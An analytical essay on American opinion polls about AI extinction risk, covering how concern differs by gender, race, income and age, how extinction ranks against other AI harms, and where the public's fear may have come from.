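Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey is the exception in asking about extinction itself. A smaller share of older people thought AI was at all likely to cause it, and older people were also less concerned in YouGov's poll the same month. The researchers recruited people through an online platform and used a regression to estimate how age, sex, race, income, education and party were related to their answers. They applied those estimates to the country's actual population. This corrects for a sample with, say, too many young people, but it doesn't remove the influence of age from a gap between racial groups.

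The same method can produce an estimate for any combination of traits in the model, so Rethink Priorities could in principle estimate belief in extinction among well-off white men. But if the model only added up separate effects for being white, male and well-off, the estimate would miss anything specific to people who are all three.

Rethink Priorities also ran regressions, adjusted for demographics, to see which beliefs predict worrying about AI in daily life. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was the strongest predictor. Expecting extinction within 50 years was the second strongest, ahead of thinking that AI would become more intelligent than people.

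### When adjusting misleads

In the 2024 survey, richer people were slightly more concerned in a regression that also adjusted for use of AI tools. Because income affects who uses those tools, this result may support the critics less than it appears to.

Suppose that 80% of rich people and 40% of poor people use AI, and that 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, whatever their income. Then 44% of rich people and 52% of poor people are worried. A regression that adjusts for AI use would show no effect of income, because it compares rich users with poor users and rich non-users with poor non-users, who are equally worried. But poor people are still eight points more likely to be worried, because being poor makes them less likely to use AI, and the adjustment removes this effect of income from the estimate.

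Adjusting for AI use can also create a gap where none exists. Poor people who use AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, while well-paid people may use it because their employers insist. Comparing only users would then mean comparing poor enthusiasts with rich sceptics, and higher income would seem to cause concern. This may partly explain the 2024 survey's results, though its data can't confirm it.

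For gender, the problem is probably minor. If women were 15 percentage points less likely than men to have used AI tools, that gap would make women about 0.04 points more concerned, given the coefficient of −0.26 for AI use. Leaving AI use out of the model would then raise the gender difference from 0.27 to about 0.31.

The 2024 regression also adjusted for opinions, including whether Silicon Valley should be free to innovate and whether scientists should understand every problem before releasing more AI. These opinions are close to measures of concern themselves, so holding them constant means comparing men and women, or rich and poor, who already partly agree about AI.

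Age is safer to adjust for than politics or AI use, because gender and race don't affect how old someone is. A study of extinction concern could first report the unadjusted gaps by gender, race and income, then adjust for age, and finally add politics and AI use in separate steps. Readers could then see which step shrank a gap and judge whether that adjustment explained the gap or only removed it.

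## Do groups differ in which AI danger they put first, and where did the worry come from?

Few Americans in any group seem to put extinction first among the dangers of AI, though no poll has shown whether well-off white men are an exception. The origin of the fear of extinction is even harder to establish. News stories can strengthen it, but it was widespread well before the warnings of September 2026.

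### Expecting extinction without ranking it highly

The claim that well-off white men put extinction first is about salience, or how high people rank an issue against others. In The Argument's 2026 poll of registered voters, 27% thought AI extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference that could be due entirely to rounding.

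Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They may also think no politician can prevent it.

The 6% figure is not enough to test the critics' charge. Some of those voters may have been thinking of jobs or data centres. The group is also so small that well-off white men, who are about 12% of adults, could in principle make up all of it. A breakdown by gender, race and income would help, but the crosstabs are behind a paywall.

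Groups differ little in whether they expect AI to become a more important political issue. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 76% of men and 72% of women expected this, as did 76% of white and 75% of Black voters.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose people misusing AI while 33% chose AI agents. The question doesn't separate present harms from extinction, because misuse might also kill everyone, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a plague. Quinnipiac's summary of the question gives only national figures, with no split by gender, race or income.

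### Extinction against jobs, bias and misinformation

Extinction usually ranks near the bottom when pollsters ask about several harms. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about its effects on privacy and 76% about its effects on government surveillance, but 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

Clearer Thinking's survey produced a similar order. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* ranks the survey's 16 concerns by average rating. Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Bias and discrimination came tenth, inequality eleventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Most of the differences among the lower items are too small to trust, and superintelligence still averaged above "somewhat concerned".

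The survey's short definition of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity, and about half of respondents also read that an out-of-control superintelligence could end all life on earth, so the item partly covered extinction. Travis M. found no notable correlation between concern about superintelligence and gender or income, though women were somewhat more worried than men about armed drones and inequality. The study didn't test whether concern varied by race.

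People may rank a danger low because they think it is unlikely, even if they think it would be terrible. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

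The researchers in that survey, at least 99 of whom were men, thought existential risks less likely than the voters did. This counts against the idea that mainly male technologists hold this fear. But the team emailed 8,000 people and got 120 responses, so the researchers who replied may not be typical. They were also a general group of researchers who had published machine-learning papers, not the safety advocates the critics had in mind.

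YouGov's polls allow a rough comparison of groups' priorities. Respondents rated each danger separately, so a useful measure is the share of a group very concerned about another danger minus the share very concerned about extinction. A small difference means the group placed extinction relatively high.

| Poll and other danger | Group | Very concerned about extinction | Very concerned about the other danger | Difference |
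|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: AI replacing jobs | Men | 14% | 44% | 30 points |
| | Women | 14% | 52% | 38 points |
| March 2025: AI spreading political propaganda | White | 12% | 57% | 45 points |
| | Black | 23% | 39% | 16 points |
| Early 2026: technology's effects on discrimination | White | 14% | 23% | 9 points |
| | Black | 18% | 43% | 25 points |

Every group in the table worried more about the other danger than about extinction. The critics have a point about discrimination, because Black respondents put it much further above extinction than white respondents did. The gap was 16 points larger among Black respondents, which exceeds the margin of error of at most about 11 points. A white speaker who treats extinction as comparable to discrimination is therefore further from typical Black opinion than from typical white opinion.

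The pattern reverses for propaganda, with white respondents putting it much further above extinction. This result is also well outside its margin of error. So white Americans don't generally rank extinction higher among AI's dangers. They worry less about discrimination and more about propaganda. The difference between men and women over jobs fits the critics' argument, but it is small enough to be chance.

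There is less evidence on income. In a Fox News poll, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 37% of those earning less. Men and women hardly differed on this question. But voters who expect the gap to widen aren't necessarily worried about it.

Worry about jobs and misinformation is also common in most groups. In Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), 71% of women and 62% of men expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* found worry about misinformation in every demographic group, most often among women and older voters.

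The clearest forced choice between AI dangers comes from a test of campaign messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to test which warnings about AI would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times.

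In a test of messages on six AI themes, those about jobs made people most willing to act and those about existential risk least. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Women responded especially well to messages about children. The test did not measure fear, and a person may be frightened of extinction but see no use in a petition. The researchers weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and vote, but not by race or income, so the test is a poor guide to differences by race or income.

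### Do extinction stories distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether individuals are distracted in the way critics claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

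In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

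The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

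In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Among ordinary readers, worry about one kind of harm doesn't seem to reduce worry about the other, at least in the minutes after reading a few headlines, though years of coverage could have a different effect.

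The experiments also let people rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures can pass only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lennard's complaint was about how executives avoid dealing with known harms, so these results don't refute it.

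### Did the public borrow its fear?

Several writers trace the fear to sources outside the general public. When Politico's poll appeared in September 2026, Landymore presented it as a sign that Americans believed what AI leaders told them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an earlier Washington Post article that traced the idea to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North promote a framing that attracts investment while poorer countries bear the costs.

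Others attribute the worry to fiction. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction writers' imaginations, not from the state of the technology.

The statement of May 2023 was the most prominent warning from technologists before 2026, but concern in YouGov's polls fell from 46% the month before it to 36% in late 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the statement. These findings are evidence against the idea that technologists' warnings drive public fear.

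That is evidence against a simple version of the argument, but YouGov's first poll came days after the open letter calling for a pause, so the 46% may already have included some people whose worry came from the letter. No poll asked the same question before the public had heard such warnings.

The warnings of September 2026 can't have created the belief that AI is likely to destroy humanity, because most Americans had already expressed it 11 months earlier. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63% said it was likely to escape human control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) dates the start of the warnings to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Days later, a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

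The warnings could still have strengthened the worry, but polls taken only afterward can't show by how much, and Politico's and Quinnipiac's questions differ too much from YouGov's to compare the levels. Quinnipiac asked in both March and late September whether AI will do more good or harm in daily life. The share expecting more harm changed little, reaching 53% in September, but fear of extinction could have risen separately.

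The best evidence that elites influenced public opinion is that YouGov found extinction concern had risen among liberals, whom Engagious had found more receptive to warnings from AI executives. But some of that rise may have come before September. Conservatives had access to the same news and didn't become more worried, so people weren't simply repeating whatever they heard.

### What the source of a belief can show

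Even if every worried American got the idea that AI could end humanity from a technologist or a film, that wouldn't make it false. Whether it is true depends on what the systems can do and whether engineers can control them. Most people similarly learned that smoking causes cancer from doctors and newspapers, and few could describe the studies behind it.

Where the worry came from affects how strongly the polls count as evidence of danger. If millions of people trust the same few experts, their agreement adds almost nothing to the experts' own reasons. Campaigners who cite a worried majority as evidence that the risk is real make a similar mistake to critics who dismiss the risk because rich men talk about it.

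A belief picked up from others can also be sincere. SmarterArticles contrasts people's fears with their habits. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person giving up chatbots would not noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, so continuing to use them isn't much evidence that the fear is insincere. Voters rank AI low among political issues, which is a better reason to think the worry is often shallow.

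### Would a different messenger change who worries?

If most of the people warning about extinction are white men, their warnings could be less persuasive to other people. Someone who has no time to study AI may reasonably judge the danger by whether people like themselves are worried. Women and non-white Americans might therefore notice that nobody like them is giving the warnings and conclude that the problem is somebody else's. Even if polls show these groups are as worried as white men, they might have been more worried had they heard the warnings from people like themselves.

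Rethink Priorities has replied that its surveys show no sign that male messengers are putting women off. Women in the surveys were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development, support regulation and expect harm from AI. If the messengers were having that effect, one would expect women to be less supportive of such measures than men.

The reply is good evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Women are generally more negative about technology than men, so they might favour a pause by an even wider margin if more women were calling for one. Most of the reply's evidence is also about policy and general harm, and women are no more concerned than men when pollsters ask about extinction. A messenger effect specific to extinction could partly explain this, though there are simpler explanations.

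Rethink Priorities suggested an experiment to test this theory. Researchers would show people the same warning about extinction but randomly vary who gave it, for example a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman with the same job and qualifications. A control group would read no warning. If women became more concerned after hearing from a woman than from a man, and men didn't, that would support the theory's account of how the messenger's gender matters.

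Such a study would have to be large. With concern at about 45%, roughly 760 women would have to read each version for a five-point difference between versions to exceed its margin of error. Showing that the effect was five points larger among women than among men would take about 1,500 people of each gender per version, or some 6,000 in all. Testing race as well would take thousands more.
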